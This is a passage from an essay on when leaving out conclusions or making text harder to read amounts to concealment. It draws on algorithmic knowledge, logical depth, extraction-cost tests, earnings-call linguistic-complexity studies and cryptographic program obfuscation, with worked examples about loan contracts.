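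The theory doesn't limit what the algorithm can be. Halpern and Pucella show that for any finite list of statements, there is a model in which the agent knows exactly those statements. A critic of the lender can therefore use algorithmic knowledge to specify which reader they have in mind, but not to show that they chose the right one.

Another weakness is that the algorithm answers only the questions someone puts to it. Aaronson discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Similarly, a reader who would say "Yes" to "8051 = 83 × 97" counts as knowing the factors, even if they would never have thought to try 83. When a sender leaves a conclusion unstated, nobody has put it to the reader, so the fair test is an open question, such as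 "What will this loan cost?"

Aaronson suggests that knowing an answer usually means having a fast method for a whole family of such questions. A reader may have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring. But the same question can belong to many families. People find it hard to tell whether a large number is prime, but easy if the number ends in 0, as 432,150 does. Aaronson therefore asks whether the reader has a fast method for some family that includes the question, and recognises that the question belongs to it. Pomerance knew how to factor a difference of squares but didn't notice in time that 8051 was one. A sender can therefore make a conclusion much easier to reach without stating it, for instance by adding "note that 8051 is 8100 − 49".

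Artemov and Kuznets (2009), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, test an account of knowledge by whether some method always finds a proof of a known statement F in time polynomial in the length of the claim "F is known". The standard account fails unless P equals NP, because that claim is only one symbol longer than F, however hard F is to prove.

Artemov and Kuznets show that *justification logic* passes this test. It replaces "F is known" with "t is a justification for F", where t records the reasoning. If s justifies "F implies G" and t justifies F, then their combination, s·t, justifies G. Long reasoning therefore produces a long claim, which contains directions for finding the proof.

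By this standard, we can't say that a borrower knows the interest is £1,250 until we can give their reasons, such as the twenty-four balances. The lender supplied the premises but left out the rest of the justification. The length of the missing part doesn't always show how hard it is to work out. If a 600-digit number has a factor between 1 and some limit M, a proof of this can consist of that factor and one division. But the proof is hard to find, since a method that always found one quickly would let anyone factor the number by trying lower and lower limits. Artemov and Kuznets's stricter test therefore counts the time needed to find a proof, while an earlier version counted only its length.

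*Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014) objects that explaining a conclusion's value by how hard it was to reach "seems to beg the question" of what the derivation has added. Part of what it adds is that the reader can make a better forecast, which is what usable information measures. The paper also points out that computing usefully discards much of the information in the input. A borrower who has done the calculation needs to remember only one number.

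### The work a message saves

*Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes the physicist Charles Bennett's 1988 argument that the value of a message lies in its "buried redundancy", meaning things that the receiver could have worked out alone, but only with considerable money, time or computation. On his account, a message is worth "the amount of mathematical or other work plausibly done by its originator", which the receiver doesn't have to repeat. A sailor could calculate most of a tide table from past records and some astronomy, for example, but having the table saves that work.

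Bennett's formal measure is *logical depth*, which is unrelated to the depth of nested suppositions. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he imagines monkeys typing random programs into a computer. Let P(x) be the probability that such a program prints x and stops, and P_t(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t deep, with b bits of confidence, if

P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b)

A string x is deep relative to a time t if almost all the ways of producing x take longer than t. A million coin tosses are shallow because no program that produces them is much shorter than one that contains the tosses and prints them, and that program is fast. A million zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. The second million digits of π may be deep, since the known short programs for them are slow, but Bennett notes that this is unproven.

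Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) adds a relative version of logical depth, which fits unstated conclusions. A conclusion y is deep relative to the premises x if all the nearly shortest programs that compute y from x are slow. If factoring is hard, a 300-digit factor of N is deep relative to N, because the short program has to search for the factor, which is slow, and a fast program has to contain it, which adds about a thousand bits.

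Writing in the factor 83 adds only seven bits, so it has no depth by this measure. The same is true of any short answer. Whether White can force a win at chess is a single yes-or-no fact, so it isn't deep relative to the rules, although Aaronson estimates that perfect play would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps. Logical depth therefore suits a tide table or a long proof, but most disputes about disclosure concern short facts like £1,250.

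*Epiplexity*, the task-free measure from *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, puts a limit on the reader's computing time. Given data X, the reader looks for a program P that predicts the data within a time limit and makes this total as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, |P| is the epiplexity, which represents the structure the reader has learned, and the second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which represents what still looks random to them.

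A deterministic calculation can create information for a reader with limited computing time. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a random key of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. A reader with unlimited time finds only k bits of randomness in the string, but a polynomial-time reader finds almost n.

Other calculations create structure that a limited reader can learn. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells, each on or off, would look after 48 updates. A fixed rule updated each cell according to its own state and its two neighbours' states. Under one rule, the models quickly learned to predict the result, so epiplexity and entropy were both low. Under another, they made no progress, so entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was zero. Under a third, they kept improving as they used more computation, and epiplexity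 was high.

In all three cases, the published rule and starting row determine the final row. If the sender leaves out the final row, the reader loses almost nothing under the first rule and almost everything under the second, yet epiplexity is low for both. The time-bounded entropy of the final row, given the starting row, is therefore a better measure of how much the reader loses. Epiplexity measures how much a reader could learn from many worked examples, which would matter if a lender published thousands of contracts with their total charges to teach people how to work them out.

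### Three ways to leave out a conclusion

None of these theories covers how much effort the sender would have needed to state the conclusion. A natural criterion is the ratio of the time a reader needs to derive the conclusion to the time the sender needs to state it. If a borrower needs half an hour and the lender needs ten seconds to add a line, the ratio is 180. With 50,000 borrowers, the lender saves ten seconds by leaving the line out of its template, while its customers face a total of 25,000 hours of arithmetic.

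#### The sender computed it and left it out

Suppose that the lender's software has already calculated the £1,250 to forecast income. Stating the figure would take almost no effort, so the lender needs a reason for omitting it, though it may have a good one. The operator of a website that publishes an RSA public key keeps the two primes behind it secret. The ratio is vastly higher than the lender's, but this wrongs nobody, because visitors need the public key and have no claim to the primes. The person who set Pomerance's contest left out the factors of 8051 so that the contestants could find them. A high ratio therefore counts against a sender only if the reader was entitled to the conclusion.

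#### The sender never computed it

A sender who comes across N without knowing its factors would have to do as much work as any reader to find them, so the ratio is about 1 and the sender has concealed nothing. But senders who haven't computed a conclusion can often do so with far less work than their readers. A lender that has the terms in a database can calculate the interest in a fraction of a second, so the ratio is nearly as high as if it already had the figure. Not knowing the answer is a weak excuse when the reader was entitled to it and the sender could easily have found it.

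The number of readers matters too. If a council publishes 10,000 inspection records without the failure rate, and the rate takes an hour to work out, 500 residents who each work it out will spend 500 hours on a calculation the council could have done in one. One resident could publish the answer for the others, as analysts do for investors, but the council can't assume that anyone will.

Bennett calls an input *ambitious* if it makes a computer run a long computation. Such an input determines the result but contains no evidence that anyone has worked it out. The same is often true of published premises and their conclusions. As with the two senders of N, a critic needs evidence from outside the document, such as the lender's income forecasts, to show that someone had worked out the conclusion.

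#### The sender avoided computing it

Suppose an analyst at the lender proposes calculating what the average customer pays in interest and fees, and a manager cancels the work so that there will be no figure to disclose. The ratio is the same as if nobody had thought of the calculation, so it is no help in telling avoidance from ordinary ignorance. The difference is the motive, and the evidence of motive may be better here than for a simple omission, because someone can leave out a figure by oversight, but a manager who cancels a calculation must at least have considered it.

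The manager is concealing a suspicion about the number, which they never calculated. They would have little reason to avoid the calculation unless they expected bad news. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) examines how people can hold degrees of belief about statements that their information already settles. For example, if all we know about some very distant digit of π is that it is odd, then 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 seem equally likely, although the definition of π fixes the digit. The manager might likewise be 90% sure that the average customer pays more than a rival's customers do, and they could state that suspicion in a sentence without doing the calculation.

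#### What the ratio leaves out

A ratio also doesn't show how much effort is involved. If the reader needs ten seconds and the sender a tenth of a second, the ratio is 100, but nobody should care. The criterion should apply only when the reader needs more effort than they have available or the effort is a real burden.

A reader may also want to check a stated conclusion, so the reader's side of the ratio should be the work of deriving the conclusion minus the work of checking it. On the sender's side, the ten seconds leave out the risk of being liable for a wrong figure. That risk gives a lender reason to hesitate before stating a figure for a loan whose rate may change, but little reason when the sum is fixed.

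### Endlessly many consequences

Every message implies infinitely many conclusions. A message giving the number 8051 implies that the number is less than 8052, less than 8053, and so on. If leaving out a conclusion can amount to concealment, every sender may seem to be concealing infinitely many things.

The objection does not apply to a sender who has already computed the conclusion, because any sender has computed only finitely many. It does rule out a general duty to compute and state everything that follows from the premises. Even a list limited to easily derived conclusions would defeat its purpose, since reading 10,000 of them at five seconds each would take about fourteen hours.

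We can use reading time to decide which conclusions belong in a message. Suppose that a line takes every reader r seconds to read, and that it saves s seconds for the fraction q of readers who would otherwise have to work it out. Adding the line saves time overall if

q × s > r

If a line stating the total interest takes five seconds to read and saves half an hour of calculation, it belongs in the contract when more than one borrower in 360 would otherwise do the sum. The interest in Icelandic krónur also follows from the terms, given an exchange rate, but very few borrowers would work it out, so by this test the contract can omit it. The test is too lenient to the sender in one respect, because it counts only readers who would do the work, and the borrowers who need the line most may be those who would give up or guess.

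Because a long document has so many consequences, it is also easy to judge its sender unfairly in hindsight. After a loss, a critic can search the document for a conclusion that would have prevented the loss, then accuse the sender of hiding it. The critic should have to show that the sender could have foreseen, when sending the document, that readers would want that conclusion. This is easy to show for the total cost of a loan, which borrowers routinely want to know. It would be much harder to show for a pattern that someone finds in the council's 10,000 inspection records five years later, using a method that didn't exist when the council published them.

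## Testing whether a cheaper presentation was available

When a contract leaves out the total interest, a reader can complain that the sender could have conveyed the same information in a form that took less effort to extract. The same complaint can be made about other kinds of messages, and checking it requires comparing the message with others the sender might have written.

Let x be the message the sender gave, Q the list of questions that the reader needs to answer, and C(x) the extraction cost of answering them from x. Let P be the set containing x and every other message x′ that meets two conditions:

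- The sender could have produced x′ at a cost of no more than s.
- The reader, given enough time, could answer every question in Q from x′ as accurately as from x.

Then

irreducible cost = min_{x′∈P} C(x′)

excess cost = C(x) − irreducible cost

By this measure, nearly all of the half hour a borrower needs for page eleven is excess. Excess cost can't be negative, because P includes the sender's own message.

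### Forty minutes and three hundred

Suppose a phone company's terms are so scattered that customers need 40 minutes to work out what leaving early would cost them. An editor puts the relevant clauses on one page with a table of fees, and customers now need only 12 minutes. At least 28 of the original 40 minutes, or 70%, were therefore unnecessary.

Suppose a pension scheme publishes a guide to the tax consequences of moving a pension abroad, and members need 300 minutes to find out what they would owe. A specialist editor cuts this to 290 minutes after a month's work, so the editor has found an excess of 10 minutes, or about 3%. The guide is much harder to use than the phone contract, but the scheme is much less to blame.

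Whether the excess hides anything also depends on the reader's time budget. If phone customers will spend 30 minutes, the company's terms conceal the exit fee and the rewrite would have disclosed it. If they will spend an hour, the terms waste 28 minutes of their time but conceal nothing. If they will spend only ten minutes, both versions conceal the fee. The excess causes concealment only when the budget falls between the times the two versions require. A critic could exploit this by assuming that pension members will spend 295 minutes, so anyone proposing such a precise budget should have to justify it.

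Small differences are also hard to measure. If members' times vary with a standard deviation of 90 minutes, a trial needs about 1,300 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-minute difference. For the phone contract, a handful of readers per version would be enough if customers' times have a standard deviation of 12 minutes. Saving members ten minutes each may still be worthwhile, since 100,000 members would save almost 17,000 hours in total, but it would be strange to call a ten-minute difference hiding.

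The test treats the subject of the message as fixed. That is reasonable for the pension scheme, which didn't write the tax code. But the phone company designed its own fees, and a flat exit fee of £60 would have taken seconds to explain. A company that invents a tariff nobody could explain in under 290 minutes would pass the test. Catching it would require comparing products as well as presentations, and asking whether customers benefit from the complexity. An exit fee that falls as the customer pays off the handset is harder to explain than a flat fee, but it may be fairer.

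### Questions, spending and audiences

The result can depend on which questions Q includes. If the only question is how much interest the borrower will pay, the best loan contract is a single sentence stating that amount. But the terms on page eleven also let a borrower work out that they will still owe £6,250 after nine payments, which that sentence would not. If Q includes every question that anyone could answer from the original, an editor can cut almost nothing.

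A sensible list is somewhere in between. It contains the questions readers have a right to have answered, plus those they need to answer to make their decision. The critic and the sender should agree on the list before the rewriting starts. Otherwise the critic can drop questions the rewrite answers badly, and the sender can add obscure ones that only the original answers. For the loan, the best rewrite probably keeps the page-eleven terms and adds the interest at the top.

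The limit s on the sender's spending also needs to be justified. Suppose that editing the phone contract and trying it on customers costs £20,000. If a customer's time is worth £15 an hour, saving 28 minutes is worth £7, so the rewrite saves time worth £350,000 in total for 50,000 customers, but only £700 for 100. One could require senders to spend up to what their readers would save. I'd treat that as a starting point, since a company may have other reasons to avoid a presentation, for example because it would reveal a confidential price agreement.

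Senders may also be short of time or skill. A manager answering a question on a live call has a few seconds to choose words and may be speaking a second language. *Causes and consequences of linguistic complexity in non-U.S. firm conference calls* links complex English on such calls to the language barrier between the firm's country and English speakers. The sender's knowledge also limits P, as with the two senders of the number N.

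Different readers may need different messages. Suppose the phone company's original terms take a professional adviser 2 minutes to read and a customer 40, while the rewrite takes the adviser 6 minutes and the customer 12. For nine customers and one adviser, the original takes 362 minutes and the rewrite 114. For nine advisers and one customer, the original takes 58 minutes and the rewrite 66. Neither version is faster for everyone, so the result of the test depends on how much weight each reader gets.

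The sender can often avoid the problem by supplying both versions, clearly labeled. Advisers then need 2 minutes and customers 12, plus a moment to pick the right version. The sender has to state which version is binding and make sure the two agree. Where only one version is possible, the purpose of the duty to disclose is the best guide to whose time matters most. If a rewrite would take every audience less time, the original takes longer than necessary, however the audiences are weighted.

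### Why nobody can find the true minimum

An editor who gets the phone contract down to 12 minutes hasn't shown that 12 is the minimum, because another editor might get it down to 8. No one can test every possible text, since there are about 10⁸⁰⁰ ways to string together 200 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

No general method can replace the search either. In a simple case, the reader is a computer that runs any program it receives, and the only question is what a certain string of characters is. The effort of extraction is measured by the length of the program that prints the string. The easiest presentation is then the shortest such program, whose length is called the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*.

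Suppose some procedure could always calculate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. We could use it to write a program that goes through all strings in order until it finds one that no program shorter than a million characters can print, and then prints that string. But this program would itself be much shorter than a million characters, so it would have printed a string that no program of its length can print. Therefore the procedure can't exist.

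If the computer's running time is limited, the length of the shortest program that prints a string can be computed by trying every short program and stopping each one at the limit, but there are too many programs for this to be practical. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) discusses the resulting problem, MINKT: given a string, a length s and a time t, decide whether some program of length at most s prints the string within t steps. Anyone who has such a program can prove it by running it, but no efficient way is known to show that no such program exists.

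Nobody has proved that MINKT is hard, since a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. But its difficulty is closely tied to cryptography. A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to reverse on typical inputs, as multiplying two large primes appears to be. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm gets the time-limited complexity wrong for a noticeable share of strings. That share can be small, perhaps one in a million for strings of 1,000 bits, so the theorem allows for an algorithm that is nearly always right.

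Editors would be satisfied with a presentation close to the shortest, but finding one is not always possible either. According to *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024), one-way functions exist if and only if there is some efficient way of generating strings for which even almost-optimal compression is hard on average. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient procedure can find a nearly shortest presentation for every kind of message, even for this very simple reader. These theorems don't show that any particular loan contract is hard to improve, because contracts are not random strings and people's reading time is not the length of a program.

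The test therefore gives a lower bound:

excess cost ≥ C(x) − C(best rewrite found)

A critic can prove that a message takes more effort to understand than necessary by producing one better version that the sender had the means to produce. A sender's failure to find a better version doesn't prove that none exists. The 290-minute pension guide may have a 60-minute version that nobody has thought of. The failure is stronger evidence the harder people have tried, so a month's work by a specialist counts for more than an afternoon's work by the scheme's own lawyers.

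Sometimes one can also set an upper limit on the excess. If a message has to convey 600 random digits and the reader takes in two digits a second, every presentation takes at least five minutes, so a table that takes eight has at most three minutes of excess. This rarely helps with contracts. The interest charge is only 3 bits, which anyone can read almost instantly, so the upper limit is close to the whole reading time.

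Similarly, cryptographers define the best-possible obfuscation of a program by comparing the obfuscated program with other programs of the same size that do the same job.

### From excess cost to obfuscation

The phone company's 28 minutes might come from a plan to keep customers from finding the exit fee, or from three departments each adding clauses over ten years without anyone reading the whole document. Excess effort for the reader is obfuscation only if the sender chose it because it keeps the reader from the fact. There are three obvious ways to establish this, or to replace it with a condition that is easier to establish.

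The most direct test is to look for evidence of intent. An email that says "move the exit fee to the back, it's losing us sales" would settle the matter, but senders rarely write such emails and rarely publish the ones they do write. Intent is also hard to establish in an organisation, because someone with a motive to hide the clause may never have seen it, and whoever wrote it may have had no such motive.

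Looking at who benefits is easier, because outsiders can often work it out. If customers who misjudge the exit fee are more likely to sign, the company gains from the confusion. But companies can also benefit from accidents. If two companies were equally badly organised and neither meant to confuse anyone, this standard would count only the one with high fees as hiding information.

Fraudulent scientists have an obvious reason to make their papers hard to check, and *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) confirmed an earlier finding that fraudulent papers have more obfuscated language than genuine ones. But of the three explanations it compared for this link, the best was "reality monitoring", the idea that people describe invented events differently from real ones. The study measured this by the lower rate of adjectives in fraudulent papers. So even when senders have something to hide,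 their writing may be obscure for another reason.

Difficult language is also weak evidence that any particular sender is dishonest. Markowitz's obfuscation measures correctly classified papers as fraudulent or genuine 60.7% of the time, and a model with over 100 measures of language did so 71.6% of the time. If one paper in a hundred is fraudulent and the 60.7% applies equally to both kinds, then out of 10,000 papers the method would flag 61 of the 100 fraudulent ones and about 3,900 of the genuine ones. Fewer than one flagged paper in sixty would be fraudulent.

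The remaining approach is to ask whether the sender knew of the easier-to-read version. Suppose the phone company's call-centre staff have a one-page table of exit fees, because managers didn't want them spending 40 minutes on each enquiry. The company then can't claim that the subject was too complicated for a table. Evidence like this is much easier to get than evidence of intent, since companies often produce summaries for their own use.

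Knowing about a clearer version doesn't prove that a company intended to hide information, though. It might leave out the table because a regulator prescribes the wording of the contract, or because its lawyers fear that customers would rely on a simplified version. The standard also favours companies that avoid finding out, like the manager who cancelled the calculation of average costs. Extending it to senders who could easily have found the clearer version would make it a standard of carelessness.

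I think intent should stay in the definition, and the best practical evidence for it is that the sender knew an easier version was available. If a sender had a version that was easier to understand, gained from not using it and can't give another reason, it is fair to infer that they meant to hide the information. A regulator who only wants customers to be informed doesn't need to show intent and can act on the unnecessary effort alone, without calling it obfuscation, much as European consumer law treats unclear information as an omission regardless of motive.

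### Estimating the two parts in earnings calls

Managers sometimes use complex language because they are explaining something complicated and sometimes because they want to obscure it, as *Strategic complexity in disclosure* and other economic models of strategic complexity assume. Economists have tried to separate these two kinds of complexity without rewriting anything. They study earnings calls, in which managers of a listed company present quarterly results and then answer questions from analysts, who forecast its earnings for investors.

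Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, developed the main method. They measured complexity with the Gunning Fog index:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with more than two syllables)

For example, a text with 20 words per sentence and 15% long words scores 14.

Their key assumption is that analysts have little reason to obfuscate, so the complexity of their language shows how complex a discussion of the business needs to be. They predicted each manager's Fog score from the analysts' score and from facts about the company, such as its size, debt, acquisitions and research spending. They treat the predicted score as the information part and the actual score minus the predicted score as the obfuscation part. For example, a manager whose answers have a predicted score of 12.7 and an actual score of 14.2 has an obfuscation part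 of 1.5.

Bushee and colleagues studied 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011, according to Arnold's (2018) digest of the paper. To test the split, they measured *information asymmetry*, which is high when some investors know much more than others. Their measure was illiquidity, or how far a share's price moves for each dollar traded, because people are reluctant to trade with someone who may know more than they do. Information asymmetry tended to be higher when the obfuscation part was larger and lower when the information part was larger. Arnold reports that the obfuscation part reduced liquidity by as much as 12% at the median. Companies that were performing badly had some of each part, so their complex language wasn't all an attempt to hide bad news.

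Bushee and Huang (2024) later used the same split to predict earnings. In the working-paper version of *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, they estimated the split on 71,648 calls and used up to 29,664 of them in the main tests. Earnings growth over the following year tended to be lower after calls with more obfuscation and higher after calls with more information.

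A one-standard-deviation increase in the obfuscation part of the prepared presentation went with earnings growth that was lower by about 0.12% of the company's total assets, only about a fiftieth of the standard deviation of growth (5.8%). The link was about three times as strong for companies whose earnings per share had matched the previous year's or beaten them by three cents or less. Those companies are more likely to have adjusted their figures to look better, so this fits with some managers hiding something.

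Bushee and Huang also found that analysts lowered their forecasts after calls with more obfuscation. The analysts took the difficulty as a sign of bad news. But their forecasts also became less accurate and they disagreed more, so they seem to have learned that something was wrong without learning how much.

#### Problems with the split

These results are hard to explain if the obfuscation part is only noise, but they don't show that it measures unnecessary effort for the reader, let alone intent.

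In Bushee and Huang's sample, the prediction accounts for 7.3% of the variation in complexity for presentations and 20.5% for answers. The rest counts as obfuscation, including the manager's personal style, nerves and any complexity in the business that the company facts don't capture. Trouble may also be harder to explain than success. If so, a manager who honestly describes a failing product would score high on obfuscation, and the company's earnings would fall afterwards.

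The statistical method also makes the obfuscation part average zero across all calls, so it can show that one manager is more obscure than others in similar companies, but not how far any manager is from the clearest available presentation. If every manager added the same five points of needless complexity, the method would classify all of it as information.

The analysts are not an independent benchmark either. Bushee and Huang assume that managers who want to inform will engage with the analysts and encourage complex questions, so the analysts' language partly reflects the manager's behaviour. An analyst who picks up the manager's obscure vocabulary will raise the benchmark and make the manager look less obscure.

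The Fog index is a poor measure of how much work it takes to extract information. Suppose the page-eleven terms read: "You will repay the loan in twenty-four equal monthly parts. With each part you will pay 1% of the balance still outstanding." This scores about 8, while the average annual report of a US company scores above 19 (El-Haj, Rayson and colleagues, 2019, *In Search of Meaning*). The borrower would still have half an hour of arithmetic to do. El-Haj and colleagues also doubt that the index tracks what regulators mean by effective communication.

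Fog scores may partly reflect how many figures a text contains. Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, found that business texts with more numbers use simpler language, even in *Wall Street Journal* articles whose writers weren't trying to make a company look good. They also showed that the number of figures largely accounts for an earlier finding that more profitable companies write more readable reports. The company facts in Bushee and colleagues' prediction don't include a count of figures, so a manager with few figures to give might look evasive, although leaving out figures is also a good way to be evasive.

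### When plain words cost experts more

Earnings calls also provide evidence that plainer language doesn't always take the reader less effort. Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking (2025), in *Information Flow and Market Efficiency*, collected 137,144 calls by 5,084 US companies from 2005 to 2019. On average, about 6% of the words in managers' answers appeared in a finance glossary with more than 8,500 entries.

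They then compared trading volume after each call with its usual level, and measured the bid-ask spread, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices. Investors who suspect that others know more may wait to trade until the call has informed them, and dealers widen the spread when they fear trading with better-informed people. After calls with more jargon, trading volume was higher and spreads were narrower. The effect on spreads faded in the longer run, which Barth and colleagues attribute to plain language slowing the information rather than withholding it.

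Jargon and trading could both depend on something else, such as surprisingly bad results that need more explanation. To separate the effect of jargon from such factors, Barth and colleagues used the Plain Writing Act, a US law signed in October 2010 to make government communications clearer. They argue that it affected listed companies through the Securities and Exchange Commission's plain-language requirements, and that the habit spread from companies' documents to their calls. Managers used less jargon after the Act, and the estimates based on this change again linked jargon to more trading and narrower spreads. The Fog index of managers' answers didn't fall, and their answers to financial questions got longer. Barth and colleagues conclude that managers padded precise terms with explanations that left more room for ambiguity.

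This matters for the cheapest-presentation test because analysts are one of the audiences. A term like "free cash flow" lets them identify immediately which quantity the manager means, while a plain paraphrase may take longer to read and leave them less sure. By the test's second condition, a paraphrase that makes analysts' answers less accurate doesn't belong in P.

But Barth and colleagues don't compare two ways of expressing the same content. A manager who gives a specific answer about debt will use more glossary words than one who talks vaguely about "exciting opportunities", so the benefit may come from saying more. They acknowledge that a lack of jargon could reflect unwillingness to disclose precise information. Their test using the Act in effect compares calls before and after October 2010, so any other change in trading between the two periods could affect the estimates, unless the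 other variables in the analysis capture it. A comparison with foreign companies supports the claim that the Act reduced jargon, but doesn't test what happened to trading.

Trading data also don't measure how well ordinary people understood the calls. Barth and colleagues accept that plain language widens the audience, and their results concern experts who are short of time, so a lender could not use those results to defend jargon in a contract for borrowers.

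### Keeping the content fixed

Both studies infer the effect of wording from calls that also differ in content. Varying only the wording would match the cheapest-presentation test more closely. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) moves toward this by generating several versions of the same earnings call, with the same quantitative content but different language. A classifier trained on past calls then predicts how analysts would react to each version, so any difference in its predictions comes from the language.

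This controls for the figures, but not for other information a manager might convey. A rewrite could turn "we will close the plant in March" into "we are reviewing our operations" without changing any earnings figures. The classifier also estimates how analysts would change their forecasts, not how long they would need to understand the call. To measure that, researchers would need to time people answering a fixed list of questions, as in experiments with rewritten contracts.

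## What program obfuscation shows about hiding in published code

It is hard to reword an earnings call without changing some of its content, but there is an exact criterion for whether rewriting a program changes what it does. Two programs have the same *function* if they give the same output for every input, even if they differ in *implementation*, the code that produces those outputs. This distinction has let cryptographers prove what authors can and can't hide by rewriting their code before publishing it.

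Suppose the lender publishes the program behind its online quotes for two-year loans at 1% a month. One programmer might write code that works out the twenty-four balances, takes 1% of each and adds up the results. Another might notice that the interest is always 12.5% of the loan and write a single multiplication. Both programs return £1,250 for a £10,000 loan and, apart from rounding, compute the same function.

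Either program fully discloses what the lender will charge, because anyone with a computer can run it. But the lender could insert steps that cancel out, give everything meaningless names and publish code that no customer can follow. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, joke that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and reproduce the winner of a 1998 contest for unreadable code, a Morse code translator that looks like random punctuation. Cryptographers call a procedure that scrambles code while preserving its function an *obfuscator*, whatever the motive for using it.

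### Hiding everything except the function

Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a *virtual black box*. Someone who had the scrambled code could learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by typing inputs into a sealed machine and reading the outputs. The formal definition uses a simulator, as the definition of zero-knowledge proofs does. Let G be the original program and O(G) the obfuscated one, which must have the same function and be at most polynomially longer. Then for every efficient reader A there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for every program G,

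|Pr[A(O(G)) = 1] − Pr[S^G = 1]| ≤ negligible

Here A takes the scrambled code as input and answers a yes-or-no question about G. The simulator S^G is given the length of G and can run G, but is not given the code. If S outputs yes about as often as A does, the code did not help A answer the question.

The definition covers only yes-or-no questions because a reader with the code can always hand over a working copy of the program. The simulator can't do this for a complicated function, because nobody could write such a copy from a list of outputs.

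Barak and colleagues give an example of how a virtual black box could be used. Alice discovers a fast way to factor large numbers and wants to sell Bob a program that breaks RSA encryption without revealing the factoring method. If the lender's code were a virtual black box, publishing it would reveal no more than offering the quote page does.

### Why no obfuscator works on every program

In 2001, Barak and colleagues published a proof that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. Two small programs, which I will call Lock and Tester, are enough to show the idea of the proof.

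Lock contains two long random numbers, α and β. It outputs β if its input is α and 0 otherwise. Tester contains the same two numbers but takes another program as input. It runs that program on α for a limited number of steps, then outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only run these programs can't tell Lock from Dud, a program that outputs 0 whatever the input. If the numbers are 128 bits long, a billion guesses have about one chance in 3 × 10²⁹ of including α. Tester doesn't help, because it outputs 0 unless the user gives it a program that turns α into β, and the user doesn't know either number.

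Someone who has the code can immediately tell Lock from Dud without understanding any of it. They feed the code to Tester, which outputs 1 for Lock and 0 for Dud. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because a scrambled Lock still turns α into β and a scrambled Tester still checks whether it does.

Barak and colleagues combine Lock and Tester into a single program that defeats every obfuscator, with an input bit that selects which one to run. A reader with the code can fix the bit at 0 and at 1 to get two programs, then run Tester on Lock.

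Circuits accept only inputs of a fixed length, so scrambling may make Lock too long to be an input to Tester. Barak and colleagues therefore redesign Tester to output the bits of α in encrypted form and to perform logical operations on encrypted bits. The reader can then work through Lock one gate at a time, however long it is, and end up with an encrypted β. Given this encrypted β, Tester outputs α.

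This version of the proof needs encryption, which depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist. But an efficient obfuscator would provide a one-way function. So if efficient obfuscators existed, the programs that defeat them would too, and the impossibility result holds without that assumption.

In a stronger version of the result, a reader can rebuild the entire original source code from any program with the same function, while someone who can only run the program can't tell a certain part of that source code from random bits. Barak and colleagues also design encryption and signature schemes with this weakness. If someone using such a signature scheme publishes a program that signs messages with their key, readers can recover the key no matter how the program is scrambled.

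Barak and colleagues' result shows that publishing a program's code can disclose more than offering the same program as an online service, even when nobody can read the code. A regulator who accepts access to a lender's quote page instead of the code may therefore get less information. However, Barak and colleagues admit that their counterexample is somewhat contrived, and the result doesn't show that a lender's quote program would be hard to hide.

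### Two programs that compute the same thing

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation* (iO). It requires that the obfuscated versions of any two programs with the same length and function be computationally indistinguishable, meaning that an efficient reader given one of them can't tell which program it came from.

For example, let x and y be inputs that are each true or false, and compare these two programs:

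- x
- x and (x or y)

If x is false, both programs give false. If x is true, "x or y" is also true, so both give true. The first program is shorter, so the author pads it with steps that do nothing. After obfuscation, a reader who tries to guess whether the original mentioned y will do at most negligibly better than a coin toss.

For a program this small, the author could publish a table of the four possible inputs and their outputs. The table is the same for both programs, so publishing it doesn't show which one the author wrote. But the table for a program with 64 input bits would need about 18 billion billion rows. Another method that always works in principle is to list all programs of the same length in alphabetical order and publish the first one that computes the same function. That search is far too slow for programs of any useful size, although Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) point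 out in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* that it would be efficient if P equalled NP.

### Building one from standard assumptions

For years, every proposed efficient construction depended on new hardness assumptions that its designers had introduced for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. The breakthrough came from Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*. They proved that iO for all polynomial-size circuits exists if four problems are hard, each with a history in cryptography unrelated to iO:

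- **SXDH.** In certain groups with a *bilinear map*, an operation that combines elements of two groups, one can hide numbers in exponents. Given hidden versions of x and y, no efficient test tells a hidden x·y from a hidden random number.
- **Learning with errors (LWE).** If every equation in a system of linear equations is slightly off, the results look random to any efficient test.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields.** The same holds if most of the equations are exact and a few are wrong by a random amount.
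- **Local pseudorandom generators.** Some generators stretch a random seed into a longer string that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits.

The proof requires these problems to resist even some attacks that take much longer than polynomial time.

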